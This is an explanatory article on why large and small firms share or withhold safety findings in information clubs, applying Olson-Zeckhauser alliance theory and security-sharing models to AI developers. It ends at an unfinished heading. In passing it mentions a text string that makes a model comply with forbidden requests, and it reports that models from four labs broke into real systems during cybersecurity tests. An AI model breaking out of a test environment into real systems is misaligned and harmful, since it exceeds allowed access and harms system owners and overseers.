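# Unequal members and the exploitation of large firms by small ones in information clubs

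## What an information club is and why unequal size matters

An information club is a group of firms that share findings and can exclude outsiders. A finding is knowledge about a danger, such as a flaw in a product, a method of attack, an accident or a worrying capability. The members are often rivals and rarely equal in size. The leader usually holds more findings than the rest, and it may give away far more than it gets back. The economist Mancur Olson described a pattern of this kind as the "exploitation of the great by the small" in *collective action* (2008), a dictionary entry restating an argument from 1965. In this pattern, the largest member of a group bears a share of the cost that exceeds its share of the benefit. Economists disagree about how widely the pattern applies, and it is not obvious that it holds for knowledge.

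Suppose a leading AI developer's security team discovers a string of text that makes the company's model comply with a forbidden request when added to it. The team fixes its own model within a week, but suspects that the string also works on rival models, because rivals train similar systems by similar methods. The developer must decide whether to warn them. A warning would protect the rivals' users and might spare the developer the fallout from a disaster at another company. It would also save competitors some expensive work, hint at how the developer tests its models, and reveal that its own product had the flaw.

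Some flaws affect many general-purpose AI systems at once. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls these flaws "universal", and defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. It compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Eight had some way of coordinating with other organisations, but recipients did not pass reports on by default, so whoever found a universal flaw had to notify each affected company separately. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also warns that failures may transfer between models, and recommends coordination centres that would route each report to the organisations subscribed to its subject. Both works mostly cover flaws that outside researchers report. When a developer's own staff find a flaw, there may be no outsider to notify the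 other companies, and if the developer keeps quiet, its rivals may not learn of the flaw until somebody exploits it.

A case from 2026 shows how several firms can face the same danger at once. In May, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests run by the vendor Irregular. OpenAI attributed its incidents to a test environment that had live internet access while the models worked on the premise that they were in a simulation. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular informed the developers in late July and later confirmed that all the breaches were part of the same issue. The four companies went public separately over seven weeks, Google last, and meanwhile press reports treated the breaches as separate breakouts. The case is not a clear example of withholding, because the vendor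 had already told the developers and the announcement dates don't show what the companies told one another in private. Still, it suggests why a developer might care what happens at its rivals, since a series of apparently independent breakouts affects the reputation of everyone who builds such models.

### How a finding differs from an army or a road

Much of the theory about unequal groups began with public goods such as armies and roads. One person's use of a public good leaves no less for anyone else, and nobody can easily keep others from using it. National defence comes close to having both properties, and a highway roughly has them, at least until it fills with traffic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* broadly defines a free rider as someone who receives a benefit without contributing towards the cost of producing it. A small country whose large neighbour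 deters invaders is safe even if it pays for no soldiers, so it has a reason to let the neighbour pay.

Findings have the first property almost completely. The same string of text can let fifty companies repair their models, and one company's use of it leaves no less for the others. An army has this property to a lesser degree, because troops guarding one border cannot guard another. Findings also differ from armies in their costs. A finding can take a group of specialists months of work and a great deal of computing to produce, after which a copy costs about as much as an email. Explaining the finding or removing confidential details may add to the cost of sharing it, but sharing still costs far less than producing it.

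Findings mostly lack the second property, non-excludability, because their owner can keep them secret. *The Free Rider Problem* calls exclusion "a problem of technology, not of logic", since broadcasters could not charge viewers for a signal sent over the air until cable made it possible. Excluding others from a finding is easier, because it mostly requires only not disclosing it. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased models of theirs had found weaknesses in cryptography. The companies will not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. A group can also keep findings secret. The *Progress Update* from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, describes a confidential exchange among its member companies and plans for shared tools too sensitive to release publicly.

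However, findings can leak even when a firm stays silent. A repair can reveal the flaw it fixes, and employees take what they know to new jobs. Growth economists usually describe ideas as non-rival and *partially* excludable, a description that *understanding economic growth* credits to Paul Romer, and "partially" seems right for findings too.

These properties explain much about why firms form clubs and whom they admit. Findings are hard to sell individually because a buyer cannot judge what a finding is worth before seeing it, and has no need to pay afterward. Firms that pool their findings avoid having to negotiate each sale. An information club also has no need to limit its numbers to prevent crowding, as a swimming club does, so its members must have other reasons for turning a firm away. They may fear leaks, want to deny a competitor something useful, or insist that newcomers bring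 findings of their own.

An information club can withhold a finding from outsiders, but it cannot withhold all of the safety that results. If three companies fix a dangerous flaw and public trust in AI holds up as a consequence, a fourth company that was never in the club benefits from that trust too. An outsider who never hears of the flaw may also cause an accident that damages the members. The club therefore provides both knowledge, which it can restrict to members, and a reduction in danger, which it largely can't. The argument about exploitation applies most directly to the reduction in danger.

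### Three meanings of "large"

"The largest member" is ambiguous, which causes mistakes when people apply an argument about military alliances to technology firms. In Olson's argument, size means *stake*, or how much a member would lose from the harm the group is trying to prevent, and therefore how much it wants that harm prevented. But "largest" can also mean having the most *findings* or the most *money*.

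In an alliance of states, wealth, stake and capability tend to go together. The richest country often has the most to defend and the biggest army. Among firms, one can easily exist without the others. A company might have put an AI assistant into the hands of half a billion people but employ few safety researchers, giving it an enormous stake and few findings. A small laboratory with an excellent testing team could be in the opposite position. A conglomerate that has only just entered the field might be richer than both but have deployed and discovered little. Irregular, the testing vendor, is a partial real example, because it held a finding that concerned four much bigger companies.

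The distinction matters because each kind of size affects something different. A firm's stake determines how much it wants the danger reduced. The number of findings it holds determines how much it can share, and probably how little it can learn from others. Its money determines how easily it can fund more research or absorb a loss. Olson's prediction concerns the company with the most to lose from an accident, which is not necessarily the one with the most findings. Below, "leader" means the member with the most findings. That member usually also has the most advanced product, and among AI developers it often has a large stake, but both need to be checked case by case.

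### Making findings and sharing them

A firm decides how much to spend on research and, separately, whether to share each finding. It can therefore spend a lot and share nothing, or run a small research programme and publish every result. In a military alliance, by contrast, a state that enlarges its army protects its allies in the same act, at least where the army would fight for them.

When a firm makes the second decision, whether to share a finding, it has already spent the money on research. If the developer in the opening example spent $5 million on the search that found its string of text, that sum is the same whether or not it warns its rivals. A sensible manager would therefore ignore it and consider only what changes if the firm shares the finding. For the same reason, the number of findings a firm supplies is a poor measure of its burden. A leader that supplies 80 of a club's 100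 findings has not necessarily carried 80 per cent of the cost. It might have made all 80 for its own products anyway and lost almost nothing by sharing them, or it might have lost a great deal by sharing just one.

A firm's decisions about how much research to do and how much to share affect each other. A firm that expects to receive good findings from its club has less reason to pay for its own research, which is classic free riding. A firm that expects rivals to obtain whatever it discovers may also cut back, because the discovery will give it no advantage. A member can also free ride in a second way, which isn't really possible with armies, by doing plenty of research and taking what the others send while keeping its own best results to itself. The two kinds of free riding look alike from the outside because the member sends little in either case. They need different remedies, since requiring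 members to disclose their findings doesn't help when a member has done no research.

### A rule for the leader's decision

The considerations on each side of the sharing decision fit into one line of bookkeeping. The rule is this reference's own, a device for keeping the arguments comparable, and no author cited here has proposed or tested it. A leader shares a finding when

protection + learning + compensation > loss from sharing.

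*Protection* is the harm the leader avoids because a finding it shared made other firms safer. It excludes the benefit of repairing its own product, which the leader gets whether or not it shares. *Learning* is the value to the leader of the findings it receives from other members. *Compensation* covers anything else it gets for sharing, such as money, votes in the club, standing or legal protection. The *loss from sharing* is what it gives up, which may be part of its lead over competitors, its reputation or its legal safety.

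Companies' own worries appear most plainly in the loss term. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that the value of sharing erodes quickly if participants fear regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. This is decent evidence of what AI developers say they fear, but it doesn't show how large the losses are, and an industry body has an interest in stressing them when it argues for clearer legal protections.

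Suppose, using invented figures, that a serious accident at a rival would cost the leader $1 billion in lost customers and new restrictions, and that sharing a finding cuts the chance of such an accident by ten percentage points. This reduction in risk is then worth $100 million to the leader. The leader also expects to receive findings worth $20 million from the other members in return. Sharing will cost it $150 million, mostly because rivals can release competing products sooner. The benefits total $120 million, so the leader will share only if compensation exceeds $30 million.

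Each term has to measure the difference between sharing and staying silent. If the other members would send the leader their findings anyway, learning drops from 20 to zero and compensation must exceed 50. If learning stays at 20 but half the expected reduction in danger never happens because some rivals ignore the warning, protection falls to 50 and compensation must exceed 80. A club whose members exchange findings out of habit, with no penalty for holding back, could therefore give its leader less reason to share than the volume of traffic suggests.

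The rule does not include the other members' gains. Even if the finding is worth 400 to them in total, a leader that follows the rule keeps it to itself unless it gets some of that 400 back in a form it values. A bargain is possible because the others could pay between 30 and 400 and still gain, but somebody has to arrange it, and each smaller member would prefer that another one paid.

The rule is a crude description of real companies. It puts money, reputation and legal risk on a single scale, and it treats a firm as one decision-maker, though the security team and the lawyers may well disagree. It also leaves out moral conviction, so if a developer's managers would warn a rival simply because people might otherwise get hurt, the rule will predict less sharing than occurs.

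Three views of what the largest member does rest on different guesses about the size of these terms. The first is that it carries the rest, because protection alone outweighs the loss. With protection at 200 in the example, the leader would share even if it learned nothing and received no compensation. The second is that it gains by sharing, because learning is worth more than the 20 assumed above or because it is compensated in some form, perhaps with standing or influence over the club's rules. The third is that it loses by sharing with rivals, because the loss outweighs the benefits, so it holds back the findings that would hurt it most to share. A leader that sends out many findings and receives few could fit any of these views. It may be protecting itself, gaining influence that doesn't show up in a count of findings, or sharing only what its rivals can't use against it.

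## The view that the largest member carries the rest

The idea that protection alone can be enough reason for a leader to share rests on Olson's 1965 argument. The most exact version of that argument is about military alliances, so it needs some adjustment to fit a club of firms that exchange knowledge.

### Olson's argument

Olson argued that people with a common interest may not act on it, though economists had often assumed they would. One of his examples was a tariff that raises the price of a crop. Every farmer who grows the crop gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organisation lobbying for the tariff, and one farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether it passes. Farmers who think only of their own income therefore don't pay.

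A small group can avoid this problem if one member's share of the benefit is larger than the whole cost. Suppose a campaign for lower property taxes costs $100,000 and would save the owners in a district $1 million. An owner with 30 per cent of the property by value would save $300,000, and would pay for the whole campaign if necessary. If a thousand owners held equal amounts, each would save $1,000 and nobody would pay. In symbols, a member has reason to provide the good alone when F × V > C, where V is the good's value to the whole group, F is the member's fraction of that value, and C is the total cost.

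Olson called a group with at least one such member a *privileged group*, which can get its public good without any organisation, agreement or pressure. In an *intermediate* group, no member gains enough to provide the good alone, but the members are few enough to notice who contributes, and they may strike a bargain. A *latent* group has so many members that nobody notices a missing contribution, and it gets nothing unless somebody compels the members or rewards them separately. A club of half a dozen AI developers is far too small to be latent. Whether it is privileged depends on how much its most exposed member has at stake and how much work the club needs done, which could be anything from a single warning to years of research.

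Because the largest member is willing to pay for the good alone, the smaller members can leave it to do so. It keeps buying until the next unit would cost more than it would gain from that unit. By then the smaller members have received more for free than they would have bought for themselves, so they buy nothing. Olson regretted the moral overtones of the word "exploitation", since nobody here cheats or coerces anyone. The largest member is still better off than it would be without the good.

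### Reaction curves and the two Atlantises

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) turned the argument into a model of NATO. The European members were closer to the front line than the United States and less able to defend themselves alone, yet they devoted smaller proportions of their incomes to defence. Olson and Zeckhauser asked whether ordinary national interest would produce this pattern, which some people attributed to American moral superiority or to irresponsible allies.

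In their model, a government buys defence until the next unit is worth exactly what it costs. Its allies' forces protect it too, so they work like a gift of income. The government takes part of the gift as extra security and spends the rest on other things by trimming its own forces. A *reaction curve* shows how much a country will spend on defence for each amount its ally spends, and it normally slopes downwards. The ally has its own curve, and where the two cross, neither country has a reason to change its spending. If one country wants far more defence than the other, its curve lies outside the other's everywhere and the two never cross. That country then buys all the defence, in the same amount it would have bought with no ally.

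Olson and Zeckhauser illustrated this with a diagram of two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which face the same costs but value defence differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unit of defence costs 4. The marginal value of defence, meaning what one more unit is worth, is 12 − q to Big and 6 − q/2 to Little, where q is the number of units protecting the country. Little therefore values every unit half as much as Big does.

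Acting alone, Big buys 8 units, the point where 12 − q = 4. They are worth 64 to it and cost 32, for a net gain of 32. Little, also acting alone, buys 4 units, where 6 − q/2 = 4. They are worth 20 to it and cost 16, for a net gain of 4.

Now the two form an alliance in which every unit protects both. If they kept their old forces, they would have 12 units, and the last would be worth nothing to either. Big wants 8 in total, so it counts Little's 4 and buys only 4 itself. But 8 units are more than Little would pay for, since at that level another unit is worth only 2 to it. Little cuts back, and Big replaces each unit that Little drops. They stop adjusting only when Big buys 8 and Little buys none.

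| | Big buys | Little buys | Big's net gain | Little's net gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart | 8 | 4 | 32 | 4 | 36 |
| Allied, each deciding for itself | 8 | 0 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Best total | 9.33 between them | | depends on who pays | | 65.33 |

Big receives two-thirds of the value and pays the whole cost, which is exploitation in Olson's sense. But the alliance does not harm Big, whose net gain is 32 with or without Little. All of the improvement from the alliance goes to Little.

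The alliance also buys too few units. Big stops at 8 because another unit would be worth less to it than the cost of 4, and it ignores that unit's value to Little, which is almost 2. Each member compares the cost of a unit with its own marginal value, but the best total is where the cost equals the sum of all members' marginal values. That sum is 18 − 1.5q, which falls to 4 at 9.33 units. Stopping at 8 therefore loses 1.33 in gains, and the loss grows as small members join. With a second Little, Big still buys 8, but the best amount rises to 10 and the loss to 4.

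The second Little also helps to separate two claims that people often confuse. Olson held that unequal groups exploit their largest member and that groups with more members serve their common interests less well. Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, describe a common objection to the claim about group size, that it depends on members having to divide the good among themselves. They also show that a larger group can be more likely to win a contest with other groups, even for a prize it must divide, if each member's effort becomes burdensome quickly enough. Sharing a finding doesn't use it up, so admitting more firms to an information club may widen the gap between what the club produces and what would be best for it, as the second Little does, without reducing what it produces.

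The result that Little buys nothing depends on ignoring what the countries can afford. Big is poorer after paying for 8 units, while Little has received them as a gift and may spend some of what it gained on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser thought such income effects were probably very important in practice. They shrink the imbalance but don't remove it. Suppose Big has exactly twice Little's population and income, with the same tastes, and buys twice as much defence, so that both spend the same share of income. Both get the same total protection, but Big has twice as many people to protect, so one more unit is worth twice as much to Big. That unit costs the same in both countries, so it can't be worth exactly its cost to both. Either Big will want to buy more or Little will want to buy less, and they will no longer spend equal shares of income.

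"Size" in this model means how much a member values the next unit of the good, which can differ from how much it values the whole. In a version of the paper for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Defense Department, Olson and Zeckhauser point out that a country that values defence less in total would still supply all of it if it valued each additional unit more. The same could happen among AI developers. A conglomerate might lose more than anyone if trust in AI collapsed completely, yet gain little from one further improvement in safety because it could survive the accidents that remain. A smaller developer that a single scandal would bankrupt might value that improvement more, which would make it the "big" member.

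### Why the largest member bargains badly

Big could try to make Little contribute. Olson and Zeckhauser thought the smaller country usually had the advantage in such a negotiation, for two reasons they credited to Klaus Knorr of Princeton University. A large country values a given amount of defence more highly, so it loses more by withholding its contribution, and its threat to do so is hard to believe. The large country also gains less from a successful bargain, because the small country would add little to the alliance's forces in any case. A small country that bargains well can secure a large addition from its ally.

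In the numerical example, if Big carried out its threat and cut its purchases from 8 units to 4, it would lose a net 8 and Little would lose 12. Big would do better if it could commit to buying nothing. Little would then buy 4 units itself, and Big would benefit from them for free, for a net gain of 40 instead of 32. But Big can't easily commit to this, because once Little had bought 4 units, Big would want 4 more. Little can foresee this, so it does better to buy none and wait.

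All of this assumes that Big cannot shut Little out. Olson and Zeckhauser argued that when the larger powers sign a treaty, they give up their strongest weapon, the threat not to defend a small ally that won't pay. They usually sign before settling how to divide the costs. Even without a treaty, abandoning an ally would strengthen the common enemy. They contrasted this with an industry, where a firm gains when a competitor goes bankrupt.

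An information club falls somewhere between the two. Its members share a danger but also compete for customers, so a leader might not mind losing a smaller member. The leader can also withhold its findings, which gives it bargaining power that Big Atlantis lacks.

### The NATO figures for 1964

If larger countries want more defence from an alliance, they can be expected to spend a larger percentage of their incomes on it. Olson and Zeckhauser tested this by using 1964 figures to rank 14 NATO members by national income and by the percentage of it spent on defence. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.490, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This was significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce so high a figure less than one time in twenty. The United States, with the largest national income, spent 9.0 per cent of it on defence, while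 Luxembourg, with the smallest, spent 1.7 per cent.

In the same figures, the United States had about 60 per cent of the members' combined income and paid about 71 per cent of their combined defence spending. If a country's benefit is proportional to its income, the other thirteen countries exploited the United States moderately. They still paid 29 per cent of the total, whereas Little Atlantis pays nothing.

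The sample has only fourteen countries, and dropping a single one can change the result considerably. Without the United States, the correlation falls to 0.36, too low to pass the same test. Without Portugal, it rises to 0.73. The figures also cover each country's entire defence budget, and the American budget of 1964 paid for forces in Asia as well as in Europe. Some of the American "excess" may therefore have had little to do with carrying NATO's smaller members.

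Olson and Zeckhauser also had other evidence. A separate set of figures for 1960 gave a higher correlation, 0.635, and differences in income per head did not explain the pattern. Among 97 members of the United Nations in 1961, larger economies tended to pay a larger share of their assessed contributions, with a correlation of 0.404. The evidence from foreign aid was less clear. The correlation between a donor's national income and the share of it given in aid was 0.770 in 1960, but in the 1962 figures, which covered 12 countries, it was 0.439 and not statistically significant.

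These results are decent evidence that larger countries gave more than their share in the early 1960s, though later NATO data and experiments provide a stricter test. The results are weaker evidence of why larger countries gave more. A country might spend heavily because it values the common good more or because it has ambitions of its own, and either motive could produce the same correlation with national income.

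### Members with reasons of their own

Portugal fits this view least well in the 1964 figures. It had the second-smallest economy of the fourteen members and spent 7.7 per cent of it on defence, a larger share than any other member except the United States. Olson and Zeckhauser's explanation, which fits their model, was that Portugal was raising troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola, then its colony. Those troops served a national purpose unrelated to NATO, though they may also have added to the alliance's strength. A member that gets a private benefit like this from its contribution has a reason to contribute that doesn't weaken when its allies spend more.

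Olson and Zeckhauser accepted the odd implication that an alliance may end up with larger forces if its members somewhat distrust each other, because they may arm against one another as well as against the common enemy. Closer unity of purpose makes both the shortfall and the imbalance worse. They thought this held only up to a point, since enough disagreement will destroy any alliance.

Safety research at AI companies looks more like Portugal's army than like pure deterrence, because much of the benefit goes to the company that does it. A developer searches for flaws in its own model largely to sell a better product and avoid lawsuits, and it would do much of that work without a club. A small developer is therefore unlikely to stop all research merely because a larger one shares its findings freely. Free riding should be worst where the private benefit is smallest. One example is research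 on dangers that arise only when many companies' systems interact, because no single company's customers would pay for it.

The imbalance also disappears when members spend all of any extra income on the good. Olson and Zeckhauser reserved the term "superior good", which economists sometimes use more loosely, for this case. A country that treats defence this way doesn't reduce its own effort when an ally rearms. Their example was Britain, which maintained or perhaps increased its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American mobilisation increasingly strengthened its side. Something similar might happen among AI developers in the months after a frightening accident, but that is no reason to expect it in ordinary times.

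Low initial costs can also keep small members contributing. A small country can perhaps get a fair amount of conventional force from the first few per cent of its income, before the cost of raising more troops starts to climb. Safety research also has cheap first steps, such as running known attacks against a new model, and a small firm may take them whatever the leader does.

### An unwelcome answer

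Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, recalls that the NATO study began at RAND in the summer of 1965, where he and Olson met and were assigned to develop an argument that would explain to America's allies why they should spend more. Their analysis disappointed their superiors because it implied that the United States was getting about as much help as it should expect. In their 1966 paper, they argued that if small countries contribute little because it suits their interests, appeals to conscience will mostly cause resentment, and only changes to the incentives, such as agreed percentages of each new expense, are likely to work.

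Half a century later, Zeckhauser saw more scope for persuasion. Besides income effects and private benefits, he listed pressure from the biggest member as something that can reduce the imbalance. He thought it would work best when the sums were small and an appeal to fairness could be more effective. Such pressure should therefore suit an information club, where passing on an existing finding often costs little. A leader may have more success asking rivals for their test results than asking them to double their research budgets.

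Zeckhauser also thought the theory had held up in other settings. When OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, cut production to keep prices high, Saudi Arabia had to make disproportionately deep cuts. OPEC is closer to an information club than NATO is, because OPEC's members compete to sell the same product. But Zeckhauser, one of the theory's originators, chose this case as an illustration and did not test it against data.

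His essay also describes a difficulty that the original model does not address. In his example, four farmers each graze four sheep on a common pasture that can feed only twelve. Three sheep each is such an obvious settlement that a village council could agree on it and enforce it. But if one farmer has three sheep, another six, a third some sheep of a larger breed, and the last an elephant, each can offer a respectable principle that favours himself. The pasture then collapses because no division stands out as the one to agree on.

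Inequality therefore makes it more likely that some member will provide the shared good without any agreement, as Olson argued, but it also makes an agreement about fair shares harder to reach. Developers would face this problem if they tried to set what each owes the others. One might contribute fifty minor flaws and another a single discovery about a model's ability to help build weapons, and there is no accepted way to compare the value of the two contributions.

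### From armies to security findings

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, studied something much closer to an information club. The US government was encouraging companies to join organisations in which they would tell one another about break-ins to their computer systems and how to prevent them. They asked how this would affect companies' spending on security, and whether the companies would actually share.

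Their model has two firms, each with data that an intruder might steal. Each firm chooses its security spending to minimise the sum of that spending and its expected loss from a break-in. Its risk falls with its own spending and with whatever portion of its security work the other firm shares. If the other firm spends 8 units and shares half of what it learns, the first firm benefits from 4 of those units.

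When a rule fixes how much each firm must share, what a firm receives partly replaces its own work, so it spends less. In one numerical case, the first firm would spend 10 on its own and the second would spend 8. When the first shares a quarter of its work and the second shares half, their spending falls to about 6.9 and 6.3, and each is exactly as safe as before. Their combined costs, including expected losses from break-ins, drop from 29 to about 24. Under other assumptions about how spending prevents break-ins, safety can rise or fall, but each firm's total costs fall in every case. As in the Atlantis example, the firms still spend too little for their joint good, because neither counts the benefit of its work to the other.

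Sharing breaks down when the firms can choose how much to share. The more the first firm shares, the less the second spends on its own research, and so the less the first receives in return. In the numerical case, if the first firm stops sharing while the second continues, the second has to raise its spending from 6.3 to 8. The first firm then receives more useful research from the second, so it can cut its own spending from 6.9 to 6 and be just as safe. The second firm has the same reason to stop sharing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that, without further incentives, the only stable outcome is for neither firm to share anything.

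That conclusion is slightly too strong. In their model, sharing raises a firm's costs only by reducing what it gets back. If the partner shares nothing, the firm's costs are the same however much it shares. The equations therefore also allow a club in which one member gives and the other only takes. The giver gains nothing from this, but even a small benefit from its partner's safety would make giving its best choice.

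Gordon and colleagues assume that a break-in at one firm neither hurts nor helps the other. They do this to set rivalry aside, noting that a firm that profits from a competitor's break-in has an extra reason to keep quiet. But the assumption also means that a firm gains nothing from protecting the other, and the view that the largest member carries the rest depends on that gain. Their result is therefore a weak objection to that view. It shows that the hope of getting findings back may not be enough to sustain sharing when partners respond by doing less research.

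Their own remedy supports this reading. The club would charge each member for the losses the others actually suffer, and pay it a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if everyone behaved ideally. A break-in at a partner would then cost a firm money, so the firm would have a reason to prevent it. In effect, the scheme creates protection where none existed. It would be hard to run, since the club would need to know how vulnerable each member was and how much it stood to lose.

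Evidence on what companies shared at the time was thin. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48 per cent of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 per cent said it notified one of the sharing centres set up for their industries. These figures do not separate large firms from small ones, or free riding from silence due to worries about reputation and competitors.

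### When the finding already exists

Big Atlantis decides how much defence to buy, and the firms in Gordon and colleagues' model set a general policy on sharing before they decide what to spend. But a developer that has already found a flaw only has to decide whether to share it.

If Big's 8 units were findings instead of forces, it could use them all, tell nobody, and still have its net gain of 32. Little would then make its own 4 findings, for a net gain of 4 instead of the 32 it could have had if Big shared. Big's size gives it a reason to make the findings, but it will share them only if it also gains from Little's safety or gets something in return.

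The gain need not be large, because sending a finding costs little. Suppose that each finding Little uses spares Big 0.5 in fallout from Little's accidents, and that sending it costs Big 0.1. Big will send all eight and gain 3.2, even though they cost 32 to make and Little contributed nothing. A club can thus be privileged for sharing findings but not for making them, because the value of one member's protection may easily exceed the cost of a warning and still fall far short of the cost of a research programme.

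By the same arithmetic, the arrangement is fragile. If Big loses 0.6 for each finding it sends, perhaps because the finding reveals something about how Big builds its products, Big sends none, although Little would have gained 28 from receiving them all. An army has no equivalent of this loss, but among competitors it may well be the largest item in the calculation.

Free riding also differs here, because it does harm only when flaws go unfound while each firm waits for another to look. If Little stops searching for flaws that Big has already found and will pass on, it saves 16 and nobody is worse off. A single warning is unlikely to cause much harmful free riding, since a rival won't dismiss its testing team over one message. It may even raise the rival's spending, because the rival has to pay to fix the flaw. Gordon and colleagues dismissed the possibility that sharing would increase a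 partner's spending as unrealistic, but it seems quite likely when the flaw is specific and urgent. But after years of dependable warnings, a small developer might reasonably plan its budget around them.

The argument also holds only if the leader has a large stake. If the largest stake belongs to a company with few findings of its own, that company must find a way to get the leader to act.

Where one developer has both the findings and the stake, the view predicts fairly definitely that it will keep warning rivals that have never warned it, and that it will try hardest with those whose accidents the public would blame on the whole industry. If a leader cuts off members when they stop reciprocating, it must care about more than protection.

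## The view that the largest member gains by sharing

A leader may gain from sharing even when the other members have little to teach it. If shared findings make customers trust the whole industry's products, the leader can sell more or charge more. And if an accident at the weakest firm would bring the leader new rules and lose it customers, the leader protects itself by helping that firm. The commercial argument comes from a formal model of competing firms, while the accident argument draws on the history of nuclear power and on models of technology races, though in some of the race models, helping makes matters worse.

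### Two firms, two stages

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, studied the same kind of American sharing centre as Gordon and colleagues, whose model left out competition for customers. Gal-Or and Ghose modelled two firms that sell similar products. In the first stage, each firm chooses its level of security, t, and the portion of its security knowledge to share, s, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). In the second stage, each sets its price, p. The firms anticipate this price competition when they choose security and sharing.

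Firm i, whose rival is firm j, sells the quantity

q<sub>i</sub> = a<sub>i</sub> − b₁p<sub>i</sub> + b₂p<sub>j</sub> + B<sub>i</sub>.

Here a<sub>i</sub> is the firm's basic demand, which serves as the measure of its size. Its sales fall by b₁ for each unit it adds to its own price and rise by b₂ for each unit its rival adds. The second effect is always smaller than the first. If b₂ is zero, the firms serve separate customers, and the closer it comes to b₁, the more alike their products are. The last term, B<sub>i</sub>, is the demand that the firm gains or loses because of security:

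B<sub>i</sub> = t<sub>i</sub> − kt<sub>j</sub> + dt<sub>j</sub>s<sub>j</sub> − g<sub>i</sub>.

The firm's own security attracts customers, and its rival's security draws some of them away, at a rate k between 0 and 1. The third term, the benefit of what the rival shares, multiplies the rival's security by the rival's openness because a firm that has invested little has little to share. The coefficient d measures how much the shared knowledge raises demand. The last term, g<sub>i</sub>, is the cost of leaks. It grows as firm i shares more and shrinks as its rival shares more, because leaks that embarrass the rival send some customers to firm i.

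Gal-Or and Ghose had real leaks in mind, such as the one alleged in January 2003, when the security company NGSS accused CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, of passing on flaws that NGSS had reported to it in confidence. NGSS believed that potential competitors had received them, and it broke off relations with CERT.

### Why a firm would help its competitor

Firm i's own sharing does not raise B<sub>i</sub>, because the firm bears the risk of leaks while the extra demand goes to its rival. Firm i shares because it gains in the second stage. Customers trust the rival more, so the rival has less need to compete on price and can charge more. Firm i can then raise its own price without losing as many sales.

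The algebra shows how large the help must be. For given levels of security and sharing, firm i's price settles at

p<sub>i</sub> = [2b₁(a<sub>i</sub> + B<sub>i</sub>) + b₂(a<sub>j</sub> + B<sub>j</sub>)] / (4b₁² − b₂²),

and its revenue is b₁ times the square of that price. Sharing a little more pays only if b₂ times the rival's gain in demand exceeds 2b₁ times the sharer's own loss from leaks. Since b₂ is smaller than b₁, the rival must gain more than twice what the sharer loses.

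Suppose, using invented numbers, that b₁ is 1 and b₂ is 0.8, and that two equal firms each charge 10 and take in 100. One of them shares a finding that costs it 1 unit of demand and brings its rival 5. Once both have adjusted their prices, the sharer charges about 10.6 and takes in 112, while its rival charges 12.7 and takes in 162. If the finding brought the rival only 2 units, the sharer's revenue would fall to about 98. The sharer breaks even when the rival gains 2.5 units.

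This explains one of the model's stranger results, that closer competitors share more. In this model, firms with separate customers don't affect each other's prices and so have no reason to share anything that might leak, while firms with nearly identical products gain the most from competing less on price. Part of that gain comes from customers, who pay higher prices, and Gal-Or and Ghose warn that a club that moved from coordinating security to coordinating prices could leave the public worse off.

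Even with this reward, the firms share too little. Each firm shares only if its rival would gain more than twice what the firm itself would lose, whereas an association maximising their joint profits would accept a much smaller gain. An association that also counted the benefit to customers would share even more.

The rule for the leader's decision counts weaker price competition as compensation, although the other members never agree to provide it. To share for this reason, a leading AI developer would have to expect a more trusted rival to price less aggressively. That seems plausible when both sell to the same banks and hospitals, but is much less plausible when the rival gives its models away to win users.

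### Why spending and sharing reinforce each other

In the 2003 model, a firm spent less because what it received from its partner replaced its own work. Gal-Or and Ghose find instead that when one firm shares more, the other also shares more and raises its level of security, as long as k is not too large. Economists call such choices *strategic complements*.

Within a single firm, security and openness reinforce each other because the rival's gain depends on the firm's security knowledge multiplied by its openness. A firm with more security knowledge gives its rival more for the same degree of openness, so sharing does more to soften competition. Openness also makes security more profitable. When a secretive firm invests, it takes customers from its rival, which responds by cutting its price. When a firm that shares invests, its rival gets some of the benefit and responds less aggressively.

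Gal-Or and Ghose attribute the difference from the 2003 result mainly to customers. Security in their model wins sales as well as preventing losses, which was its only benefit in the earlier model. A finding received from another firm also makes the next improvement in security cheaper. Both effects lead a firm to buy more security.

But the two models' results differ less than they appear to, because the models measure slightly different things. Gal-Or and Ghose note that t can stand for the level of security a firm attains, and that a rival's findings let the firm reach that level at a lower total cost. A firm could therefore become safer while its security budget shrinks. This may be enough for a club that aims to make products safe, but the budget also matters if the club wants its members to keep making new findings, and the 2005 model doesn't guarantee that the budget will grow.

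In the model, a firm also gains by going first. Suppose one firm joins the club and commits to a level of security and sharing before the other decides. It knows that the more it shares, the more the second firm will share, so it shares more than it would if both chose at once, and both earn higher profits. Big Atlantis faced the opposite situation, since Little Atlantis bought less whenever Big Atlantis bought more. Whether a leader should move first thus depends on whether the others will respond to its sharing by doing more or less.

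A leader that goes first must also be unable to back out easily, because once the second firm has made its choice, the first would earn more by sharing a little less than it promised. A published policy that would be embarrassing to withdraw might make it keep its promise, but a private assurance probably wouldn't.

Gal-Or and Ghose cite InfraGard, an American programme for exchanging security information, as a case where some organisations joined early while others waited to see what happened. It had 277 members in October 2000 and more than 6,700 by February 2003. This growth fits their account, but it would also fit a government recruitment campaign or a rising fear of attacks. Membership figures also don't show how much information anybody shared.

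### Does the result cover a leader?

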